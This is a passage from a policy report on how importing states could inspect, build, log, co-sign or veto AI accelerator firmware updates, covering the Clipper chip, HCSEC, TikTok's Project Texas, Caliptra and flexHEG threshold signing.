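The Clipper chip, which NVIDIA's David Reber cited in arguing against kill switches, is the best-known failure of key escrow. The Clinton administration proposed it in April 1993 to encrypt phone calls while still letting police listen. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent the key for that call in an extra block of data, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could obtain the two halves, recover the call's key and listen.

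The receiving chip checked the extra block with a 16-bit checksum, a short number that shows whether data are valid. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, pointed out that there were only 65,536 possible checksums. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The call would still be encrypted, but the block would be useless to the police. Few people bought Clipper phones anyway, and the government abandoned the scheme within a few years.

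Reber also argued that the mere existence of a government backdoor had undermined users' trust. The comparison with Clipper is a good argument against a kill switch, and equally good against depositing firmware signing keys. Blaze's attack also suggests that the people an exporting state wants to restrain may find a way around its controls.

The argument is much weaker against depositing source code. A stolen Clipper key would have exposed a phone's calls, and a stolen signing key would let an attacker change a device, but stolen source code would do neither by itself. It would help an attacker look for flaws, which is a real risk, but the attacker would still have to find one and get access to a machine. Source escrow also requires no change to the chip, whereas Clipper needed special hardware in every phone.

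### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets the same file, down to the last bit. To achieve this, programmers remove everything that varies between builds, such as the time, the computer's name or the order in which it reads files. Debian, a free operating system, has done this for the great majority of its thousands of packages.

Reproducible builds would have saved HCSEC years of work. They would make an escrow agent's comparison almost automatic and let several inspectors check one another's results. If laboratories in Brazil, India and Norway each built a firmware release from NVIDIA's source and published the same hash, an importing state that had seen none of the code would have good evidence that the source and the release matched. A vendor could fake this evidence only by deceiving or persuading all three laboratories.

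Reproducible builds have limits. The public can't repeat the build if the source is secret. A compromised compiler could insert the same malicious code into every copy, so somebody has to inspect the tools too. A reproducible program can also still have many flaws.

### Public logs of released firmware

A firmware log is a public list to which a vendor adds the hash of every release. The vendor cannot remove or change an entry without detection. The usual design is a Merkle tree, which repeatedly combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Changing any entry changes that final hash, and outsiders keep copies of it. To prove that a release is in a log of $n$ entries, the vendor needs only about $\log_2 n$ hashes, or 20 for a log of a million.

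Google has kept a log of this kind for its Pixel phones since 2021. Apple goes further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI features. It publishes the measurements of every production release in a log, and its phones send data only to servers whose software is listed there.

For accelerators, a log would mainly protect against firmware altered for a particular target. If NVIDIA, or someone who had stolen its key, sent one country altered firmware, the file's hash would either be missing from the log or appear there publicly. Operators could look up the hash before installing the firmware. A log would also give officials the complete release history that NVIDIA's website doesn't provide. It would not show what the code does, and it need not expose trade secrets. No accelerator vendor appears to run a public log for its firmware, though NVIDIA's published reference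 values would be a natural starting point.

### Independent reviews through the Open Compute Project

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. In 2023 it launched S.A.F.E., a programme in which approved security companies review firmware for vendors. The *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* includes GPUs and other accelerators in its scope.

The vendor usually chooses and pays the reviewer, though a customer can also request a review. The vendor and reviewer agree on which threats matter and which code to examine. The reviewer reads the code and reports its findings, the vendor fixes the problems, and the reviewer checks the fixes. The reviewer then issues a short public report, which shows that a review took place and lists remaining problems but leaves out most of the detail. The report identifies the firmware by its hash, so an operator can check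 whether it has the reviewed version. NCC Group, one of the reviewers, stresses that the review is not a pass-or-fail test.

In one of these reviews, NCC Group found 26 flaws in Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that checks its firmware, and the developers addressed them before the report came out. Firmware maker AMI has had two products reviewed, but both were open-source "community" editions, so the results may not apply to the versions that server makers adapt and sell.

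Participation by accelerator vendors is thin:

- **AMD** was one of the first companies to try publishing a short report on a GPU, the MI300X, according to Microsoft.
- **NVIDIA** founded Caliptra together with AMD, Google and Microsoft, as IOActive (2026) notes in a brochure for its own reviews. This is a contribution to future chips, and no S.A.F.E. report on an NVIDIA accelerator appears to be public.
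- **Huawei** does not appear to have published a report on its Ascend accelerators either.

In their launch announcement, carried by ThePrint, the founders of S.A.F.E. criticised audits that examine a device once and miss problems introduced by later updates. S.A.F.E. therefore allows shorter follow-up reviews of the changes. An importing state should still check the date and hash of a review before relying on it. In January 2026 OCP added S.O.L.I.D., a set of security requirements for each type of device. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes it as the missing standard for vendors to build towards.

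For most governments, these reviews are the cheapest way to have an expert read the source. A buyer could require a current report in its purchase contract. The main weakness is that the reviewer works for the vendor. A government worried only about ordinary flaws can probably accept this, but one that suspects the vendor of hiding something would want to choose the reviewer itself and see the full findings.

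### Trade secrets, staff and the speed of releases

Vendors object that firmware source contains valuable secrets, and it could tell a competitor a good deal about how a chip works. NVIDIA also cannot hand over code that belongs to Broadcom or another supplier. But Huawei accepted the risk at HCSEC, where its own security teams approved the Banbury building to hold all of the company's source code. Inspectors can work under similar conditions, on isolated computers and without taking copies home. Other suppliers would have to consent separately, and any code they withheld should be listed so that the government knew what its inspectors had not seen.

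Finding the inspectors may be harder. The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016) records 359 applications between April and December 2015, which led to 29 in-person interviews, 12 offers and nine acceptances. One of the nine withdrew. Some candidates lacked the skills, and others could not get security clearance. A smaller country would struggle to recruit even ten such people.

In 2019 HCSEC completed 42 product evaluations with between 34 and 39 staff, or a little more than one per person. If reviewing one accelerator firmware release took the same effort, a country that used five server models with six releases each a year would need nearly 30 inspectors. This estimate is rough because a release may contain firmware for a dozen parts or change only one. AI models could do much of the first reading, as in Moore's project, though people would still have to check the results.

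Countries could also share the work of inspection. Britain could not benefit from other countries' inspections because Huawei supplied so many versions of its software, including five for 5G base stations across four British operators in 2019. NVIDIA publishes one B200 package for its customers, so a single inspection could serve every country that trusted the inspectors.

Speed is the most difficult objection. HCSEC aimed to evaluate each product at least every two years. At the B200's recent pace, NVIDIA would issue about seven releases in that time. Inspectors could keep up only by studying the first version thoroughly and then reading only the changes. That approach works if the changes are small and the vendor identifies them. Huawei's patches often altered a large part of the product, which forced HCSEC to start again. AMD's release 25.06.10 changed only one component, and a reviewer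 with the source could probably have checked it in days.

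## What local builds and shared signing could change

An importing state could read every line of an accelerator's firmware and still be unable to install a repair, because the chip accepts only code that the vendor has signed. Some governments hope to gain more control by moving part of the update process onto their own territory. This usually goes by the name of localisation, but the word covers at least four arrangements:

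- **A domestic store.** A national authority keeps approved copies of the vendor's update packages, and operators may install firmware only from there.
- **A domestic build.** The vendor hands over its source code, and a national body compiles the firmware that operators install.
- **A domestic signature.** The chip runs firmware only if both the vendor and a national authority have signed it.
- **Domestic chips.** A company under the state's own law designs the accelerator and writes its firmware.

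| Form | Is the state told? | Can it read the update? | Can it show that what it read is what runs? | Can it refuse or delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic store | Yes, if operators obey | No | No | Yes, if operators obey |
| Domestic build | Yes | Yes | Yes, if attestation matches the local build | Only if it also controls delivery |
| Domestic signature | Yes | No | No | Yes, and the chip enforces it |
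| Domestic chips | Yes, if its law requires notice | Yes, if its law requires access | Possibly, with repeatable builds | Yes |

A country could set up a store almost at once, because operators already download packages for machines like the B200 by hand. It would need a secure server, a few staff and probably the vendor's permission to redistribute the files. The store would also keep the intermediate packages that a frozen cluster needs later, even if the vendor withdrew them. However, the chip wouldn't check whether a package came from the store, so an operator could still install an unapproved release downloaded straight from NVIDIA. The authority would find out only from a later attestation report or version list.

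A domestic build asks much more of the vendor. For accelerators it could work as follows:

1. The vendor sends the source code and build tools for a new release to the national builder.
2. The builder inspects the code and compiles it.
3. The vendor compiles the same source and confirms that the two results match.
4. The vendor signs the firmware.
5. The builder checks that the signed file contains its own build, then releases it to operators.

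Operators would run the local build every day, whereas source code in escrow stays in reserve until something goes wrong. The vendor would insist on the comparison in step 3, because otherwise it would be signing code that somebody else had compiled and might have altered. It could also refuse to sign, so even a state with its own complete build system would depend on the vendor for every release.

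### Project Texas

The largest known attempt at a local build was Project Texas, which the app TikTok proposed to address the US government's security concerns. TikTok belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance and had been negotiating with the government over security since 2019, according to Lawfare. The proposal gave a central role to Oracle, an American cloud company.

In *About Project Texas*, its description of the plan, TikTok promised that Oracle and another outside inspector would test all code, including every later update, before it entered a secure environment in the United States. Oracle would then compile the app and deliver it to the app stores. In theory, the arrangement answered the first three questions, because American reviewers would know of each update, read it, and know that the app on people's phones came from the code they had read.

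TikTok also created a US subsidiary, USDS, to handle Americans' data and content moderation. Lawfare reports that the USDS board was to answer to CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments, not to ByteDance.

Progress on the code was slow. According to a timeline that TikTok gave to Maryland's legislature, the project began in March 2021 and Oracle's source review began in August 2022. In May 2023, BNN Bloomberg reported that Oracle had begun inspecting portions of the source code in a special centre but did not yet have full access. The British inspectors of Huawei's equipment also had only part of the code for years. It is unclear whether Oracle ever built the public app and delivered it to the app stores as planned.

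TikTok and Oracle spent "several years and billions of dollars" on the partnership, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle’s Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025). That sum also paid for storing a huge social network's data, so it isn't a good estimate of what a firmware build would cost.

### Why US officials rejected it

TikTok offered to make these promises binding in a national security agreement. It negotiated with the government for more than two years, through dozens of meetings and scores of drafts, before the government rejected the offer. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. TikTok challenged the law in the federal appeals court in Washington. The D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld it and explained why officials had rejected the offer.

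Some of the reasons concerned the code. TikTok's proposal gave Oracle 180 days for its first review. Based on long technical conversations with Oracle, officials doubted that the company could review the code adequately, despite its resources. They added that even if someone could verify every line, China could still exert influence through commercial features that a code review would not identify. TikTok's witnesses acknowledged that ByteDance would "remain completely in control of developing the Source Code", partly with staff in China.

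Other reasons concerned trust. Some data would still have gone to China, and ByteDance's executives would have kept some control over the US business. Officials did not think they could monitor whether the company was keeping its promises.

TikTok also offered the government what it called a "kill switch", which officials could use if the company ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on protected data. The government called it a "temporary stop" and objected that intelligence suggesting a threat would not be enough to trigger it. An importing state that negotiates a right to block firmware should expect the same argument over which reasons justify a block.

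The court treated the adequacy of Oracle's review as a matter of judgement and deferred to the government, without finding that the local build had failed. The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the decision 9–0 in January 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*). The case is therefore good evidence of what a suspicious government will accept, though it reveals little about what a code review can detect.

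### What replaced it

In January 2026, ByteDance completed a deal that put TikTok's US business into a joint venture with non-Chinese investors. The venture stores American users' data on Oracle's servers, reviews the app's code and retrains the recommendation algorithm on US data. Fortune (2026) observed that this looks much like what ByteDance proposed years earlier. The main change was in who owned the company that reviews the code.

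ByteDance still supplies the algorithm under licence. When the terms emerged, a spokesperson for the House committee on China told Fortune (2025) that there could not be "any shared algorithm with ByteDance". In an announcement published by its investor Silver Lake, the venture promises to review and validate source code "on an ongoing basis" with Oracle's help.

In a letter to Oracle's chief executives, Senator Edward Markey (2026) questioned whether reviewers would notice malicious code that China had hidden in an urgent security patch. An accelerator rule with an exception for urgent fixes would leave the same gap. Markey also asked whether Oracle's staff would read the code or only confirm that the venture had done so, and wrote that Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for information.

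### A local build for firmware

Firmware is in some ways easier to review than TikTok. TikTok's recommendations depend on a trained model as well as source code, so reading the code reveals only part of the app's behaviour. Accelerator firmware is mostly conventional code and changes far less often than a large app.

Bargaining power is the harder part, as with source-code inspection. TikTok had more than 170 million monthly users in the United States and faced a ban there, which gave it a strong reason to pay for Oracle's work. A small buyer of accelerators can't apply that kind of pressure, so a builder shared by several countries would be more realistic.

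The vendor might also distrust the builder. The Internet Governance Project (2023) criticised Project Texas because it expected American political pressure to heavily influence Oracle, and because it saw the national security argument as a cover for protecting domestic companies. NVIDIA could fear that a national builder would pass its designs to a local competitor, or look for flaws on behalf of an intelligence agency. Supervision of the builder by several governments would reduce the first fear more than the second.

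### Two signatures on one update

A domestic signature would give the state a veto without requiring it to compile anything. The best-known public design with room for one is Caliptra, the open-source block that checks a chip's firmware. Its specification requires the vendor's signature on the firmware and lets a chip also require one from the owner. Where a chip uses this option, it starts roughly as follows:

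1. The chip holds a hash of the vendor's public key and a hash of the owner's.
2. The firmware package arrives with both public keys and both signatures.
3. Permanent code in the chip checks each key against its hash, then checks each signature.
4. If both signatures are valid, the firmware runs. Caliptra includes the owner's key in its attestation evidence, so an outside checker can see whose approval the chip requires.

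In symbols, firmware $F$ runs only if

$$V_{\text{vendor}}(F) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\text{owner}}(F) = 1$$

where $V$ is 1 for a valid signature and 0 otherwise. The designers probably had large cloud companies in mind as owners, but a state agency could hold the owner's key.

Suppose a ministry buys 500 accelerators of this kind and gives the second key to its cybersecurity agency. When the vendor releases an update, the operator downloads it and sends it to the agency. The agency spends 14 days comparing hashes and looking up known flaws. It then signs the package, and the operator installs it.

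| What someone tries to run | Vendor's signature | Agency's signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update that the agency has approved | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| An update that the agency distrusts | Yes | No | Blocked |
| A repair written by the agency's own engineers | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Malicious code signed with a stolen vendor key | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Malicious code signed with a stolen agency key | No | Yes | Blocked |

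The agency can therefore block an update but cannot write one. If the vendor stops supplying firmware, the agency cannot use its key to make repairs, although the installed version keeps working unless its code contains an expiry date.

Shared signing still gives a government a stronger veto than a legal freeze, because neither an operator nor the head office of a foreign cloud company can ignore it. It is also far safer than depositing the vendor's signing key with each government. A thief who stole one agency's key would remove only that country's veto and would still need the vendor's key to install anything.

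The agency would take on some new risks. If it lost its key, nobody could update the cluster, so it would need well-guarded backups. It also couldn't easily withdraw an approval. If it signed version 5 and later discovered a flaw, the signature would remain valid until rollback protection moved past that version, which would require a newer release from the vendor. If an administrator could replace the owner's key through the BMC, an intruder who controlled the BMC might be able to do the same.

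The agency would still need to examine the code, because the release notes alone would not give it a good basis for vetoing a release.

### Which accelerators have a second key

No accelerator on sale appears to let customers add a second signature to firmware updates. NVIDIA's update procedure for the B200 has no step at which the operator adds a signature, and AMD's firmware notes for the MI300X do not mention one. Future products from either company may include Caliptra, but the vendor would also have to let the customer install an owner's key. Buyers should ask whether a chip includes Caliptra, whether they can install their own key, and which firmware the second signature covers, because a key for the GPU would not stop a change to the BMC, the drives or the network switches.

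For the driver, a country could immediately adopt a rough substitute for shared signing. Linux can refuse to load a driver unless it has been signed with a key that the machine's owner has approved. An authority could even compile the public part of NVIDIA's driver itself before signing it. The control firmware that comes with the driver is in separate files, which the authority would have to check by hash. Software on the server enforces these checks, so someone with full control of the server could switch them off.

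### When several states must approve an update

Caliptra's two signatures are the simplest case of requiring multiple approvals for an update. Petrie and Aarne's extra processor, which would accept an update only with enough approvals, is part of a design called flexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the processor as sitting between the AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof case. The processor could verify claims about how an owner uses the chip, and could also enforce rules.

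Petrie and Aarne give the approval procedure as a short program. The device stores a list of $n$ authorised signers and a required number $k$. It computes the hash of the new firmware and checks the signatures one by one, ignoring unknown signers and duplicates. It accepts the update once it finds $k$ valid signatures.

The choice of $k$ determines who can impose an update and who can stop one. The smallest group that can block is

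$$b = n - k + 1$$

| Signers ($n$) | Approvals needed ($k$) | Smallest group that can block ($b$) | Can the others outvote a single state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (vendor and owner) | 2 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 25 | 17 | 9 | Yes |

A small importing state would want $k = n$, which gives every signer a veto. The large powers might accept that rule among three of themselves, but would be unlikely to accept it among 25 countries, since any one country could then block a security fix for everybody.

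An update can also change the list of signers or the number required. In the 25-state example, 17 states could approve an update that removed the other eight from the list. An importing state should therefore ask for a higher threshold, ideally unanimity, for changes to the approval rules. Petrie and Aarne allow different thresholds for different types of update.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a related design, in which thousands of small security circuits are scattered across a chip and each stops working without a recent licence. Several parties could share control of the key that signs the licences. But the chip's maker would build the matching public keys permanently into the circuits, so a country with no role in the arrangement when the chip is made might find it hard to gain one later.

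### Forced updates

Under the simplest flexHEG arrangement, the signers publish an approved update and owners install it if they wish. The signers can't make everyone follow new rules this way, because an owner who dislikes the rules can keep the old firmware. The designers propose an expiring licence, as in offline licensing, that also names the oldest version allowed to run. They suggest that a device might have to update every three months or stop working.

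Expiry makes a veto over updates much more powerful. If three blocs must all approve each extension, any one of them could refuse to sign and make demands while everyone's chips approached their expiry date. If two approvals were enough, two blocs could do this to the third. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the last of the three flexHEG papers, calls this holding the system "hostage".

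The paper also describes a way to cheat, in which all the signers agree on a stricter update but a few secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of their data centres. Attestation would reveal the old version on chips that the others could check, but a government might move some chips to a secret site and claim they were lost in transit. The paper suggests keeping each signer's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs, which would make contradictory approvals harder to hide. How this would work in detail still needs research.

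Expiry could be less dangerous if an expired chip returned to a basic set of rules instead of stopping. This fallback would allow small computations and perhaps most everyday uses, so a hospital could keep running its models even if diplomats failed to agree. However, nobody could patch a flaw in the fallback without the owner's cooperation, and according to the paper, it would probably be very hard to build into early devices.

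### The promise that future updates will be harmless

In the researcher David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG, the device's rules would limit what any later update could contain, so that no group of signers could add a function that reported the owner's location or switched off the chip. This protection would matter greatly to an importing state.

Petrie and colleagues now think this is "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions. To enforce such a limit, engineers would have to define terms like "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise them in new code. They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could change, so it would have to be free of errors from the start. The governments that set the rules might also not agree to restrict themselves.

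They therefore favour devices that verify claims about their use and cannot be forced to update. The owner may also make binding commitments, but an update takes effect only if the owner installs it. This change helps an importing state, because the right to refuse an update no longer depends on predicting every harm it might do. They also in effect admit that shared signing controls who approves firmware but not what it contains. A state that wants to know the content still has to inspect the code, which would be easier with flexHEG because its designers want the whole system to be open source.

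### What voluntary updates mean for an international agreement

Suppose ten states agree to limit the size of their training runs and use flexHEG devices to prove they comply. Researchers then find a flaw in version 4 of the firmware that lets an owner under-report how much computing a chip has done. The signers approve version 5, and nine states install it. The tenth refuses because it distrusts the update.

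The tenth state's chips can still report truthfully that they run version 4, so the other states know its figures may be wrong, but they can't fix the problem from outside. The agreement would have to specify in advance what happens next, for example that after 90 days the other states stop accepting reports from version 4 and may send inspectors instead. If the flaw also let an owner falsify the version number, the other states would need inspectors to discover the refusal.

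Voluntary updates may nevertheless make an agreement more stable. The last flexHEG paper models two powers that must decide whether to keep an agreement or secretly break it. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. If one power breaks it, both race to build more powerful AI, and cheating does not pay as long as

$$U \times (1 - r) \times w < 1$$

Here $U$ is the value of winning the race, $r$ is the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and $w$ is the cheater's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. With $U = 1.5$ and $r = 0.1$, a power would gain from cheating only if $w$ were more than about 74%. With $U = 2$ and the same $r$, 56% would be enough.

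Under an agreement based only on verification, a cheater's chance of getting ahead should stay near 50%, because rivals who detect the violation can respond at once with unrestricted chips. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a power that got around them could race ahead while its rivals' chips stayed locked. A single firmware flaw might quickly give it that advantage. But verification leaves large amounts of unrestricted computing in place, so if the agreement collapsed, a sudden and dangerous race could follow.

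The values of $U$ and $r$ are assumptions, and the paper states that its result is sensitive to them. The model also has only two players, both major powers, so it doesn't show what a smaller importing state would gain by joining.

Ansari notes that on-chip metering of this kind still lacks working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if chipmakers built the extra processor into new accelerators, these would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older machines in frontier AI work. Adding the processor to existing servers through a modified network card would be faster.

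### Domestic chips in China

A state with its own chip company can order it to report updates, open its source code or delay a release. Outside the United States, China has made the most progress toward this. Huawei designs the Ascend accelerators and signs their firmware, so a Chinese ministry can summon and compel the vendor.

The drawback is lower performance. In April 2025 Huawei introduced CloudMatrix 384, a system that joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it could compute about 1.7 times as fast as NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 rack while drawing about four times the power. By that estimate, each Ascend did roughly a third of the work of each NVIDIA chip, and the system used more than twice the electricity per calculation. Press reports put its price at about $8 million, against about $3 million for NVIDIA's rack. These figures are more than a year old,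 and Huawei planned newer Ascend 950 chips for 2026. But they show that a country with cheap electricity and enough money can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

When the analysis firm TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C in 2025, it still found parts from Taiwan and South Korea. Programmers also commonly use Ascend chips through PyTorch, an AI framework that began at the American company Meta. But PyTorch is open source, so anyone in China can read, change and build it without permission, which makes it a much smaller problem for a government than closed firmware with a foreign signature.

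Huawei's Ascend chips are also imported accelerators for any country other than China. South Africa's draft AI policy, published in April 2026, calls for plans to reduce the country's hardware dependence on both the United States and China. TechCentral points out that more local data centres would keep sensitive data in the country, but South Africa would still have to obtain the hardware for them.

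### Domestic chips in smaller countries

South Korea has the strongest case among smaller buyers. In 2025 LG's AI research arm adopted RNGD, an accelerator from the Korean start-up FuriosaAI, after months of tests. LG reported about 2.25 times as much output per watt as with the GPUs it compared, though this result comes from a customer that had chosen the product. The chip is designed to run finished models, not to train large new ones, and is manufactured by TSMC, a Taiwanese company.

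The foreign factory is a limited concern for a government worried about firmware, because TSMC makes the chip to FuriosaAI's design and does not need FuriosaAI's firmware signing key. A hostile factory could in principle alter the hardware, and an exporting state could stop deliveries, but neither would give them control over later updates to chips already in Korea.

Foreign designs inside the chip are a bigger concern. Petrie notes in the off-switch paper that modern chips use many ready-made blocks from outside companies. Some may come with their own closed code. The rest of the server also needs firmware, and a domestic accelerator would not replace a foreign BMC, network card or drive.

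Other national projects address different parts of the problem. Meinhardt and colleagues name SiPearl in France, Rapidus in Japan and Mastiska in the United Arab Emirates as companies that present their chips as sovereign. SiPearl's first product, Rhea1, is a general-purpose processor made by TSMC, with cores designed by the British company Arm. SiPearl developed it for the German supercomputer JUPITER, which gets its accelerators from NVIDIA. Rapidus manufactures chips for other companies, which write their own firmware.

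Most countries are too small to design their own accelerators. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. If designing an accelerator cost a hypothetical $200 million and a country needed 5,000 of them, the design alone would add $40,000 to the price of each chip, before manufacturing and software. At any realistic design cost, the project would make sense only for a country that could also sell its chips abroad.

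### What "sovereign AI" offers include

Many governments will instead buy a product that American companies describe as sovereign. This is a large business. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an estimate that it brings NVIDIA about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. They sort the cloud offers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon into three types, which differ mainly in who operates the machines:

| Type of offer | Example | Who runs it | What it changes for firmware |
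|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's cloud with extra controls | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | The American company | Very little |
| Partner-operated cloud | S3NS in France, on Google's technology | A domestic company | The state can give orders to the operator |
| Disconnected cloud | Google Distributed Cloud | Local staff with security clearance | Staff have to bring updates in |

With extra controls, a customer can hold its own encryption keys so that Microsoft can't read its data. This protects the data but gives the customer no say over the firmware. Microsoft still decides when to update it, and the US government can still give Microsoft orders. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an admission that such an order is possible.

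A partner-operated cloud is more useful to a government that wants notice of updates. The French company Thales holds a majority of S3NS, so French law could require S3NS to report each firmware change and wait for approval. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is a weaker version because Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, although its staff live in the EU.

Disconnected clouds come closest to a domestic store. With no outside connection, nobody can push an update or send a command remotely, and an authority can examine every package before staff carry it in. Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated some of these systems really are. Isolation also slows updates, which weakens security as any other delay would.

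A national telecoms company usually operates the accelerators in NVIDIA's "AI factories". Having a domestic operator is useful to the state, but changing vendors later would be expensive because customers would have to rewrite much of their software. None of these arrangements gives the customer a say in what NVIDIA signs. A government that wants a second firmware key will have to ask for it before buying the chips, since nobody can add the necessary hardware afterwards.
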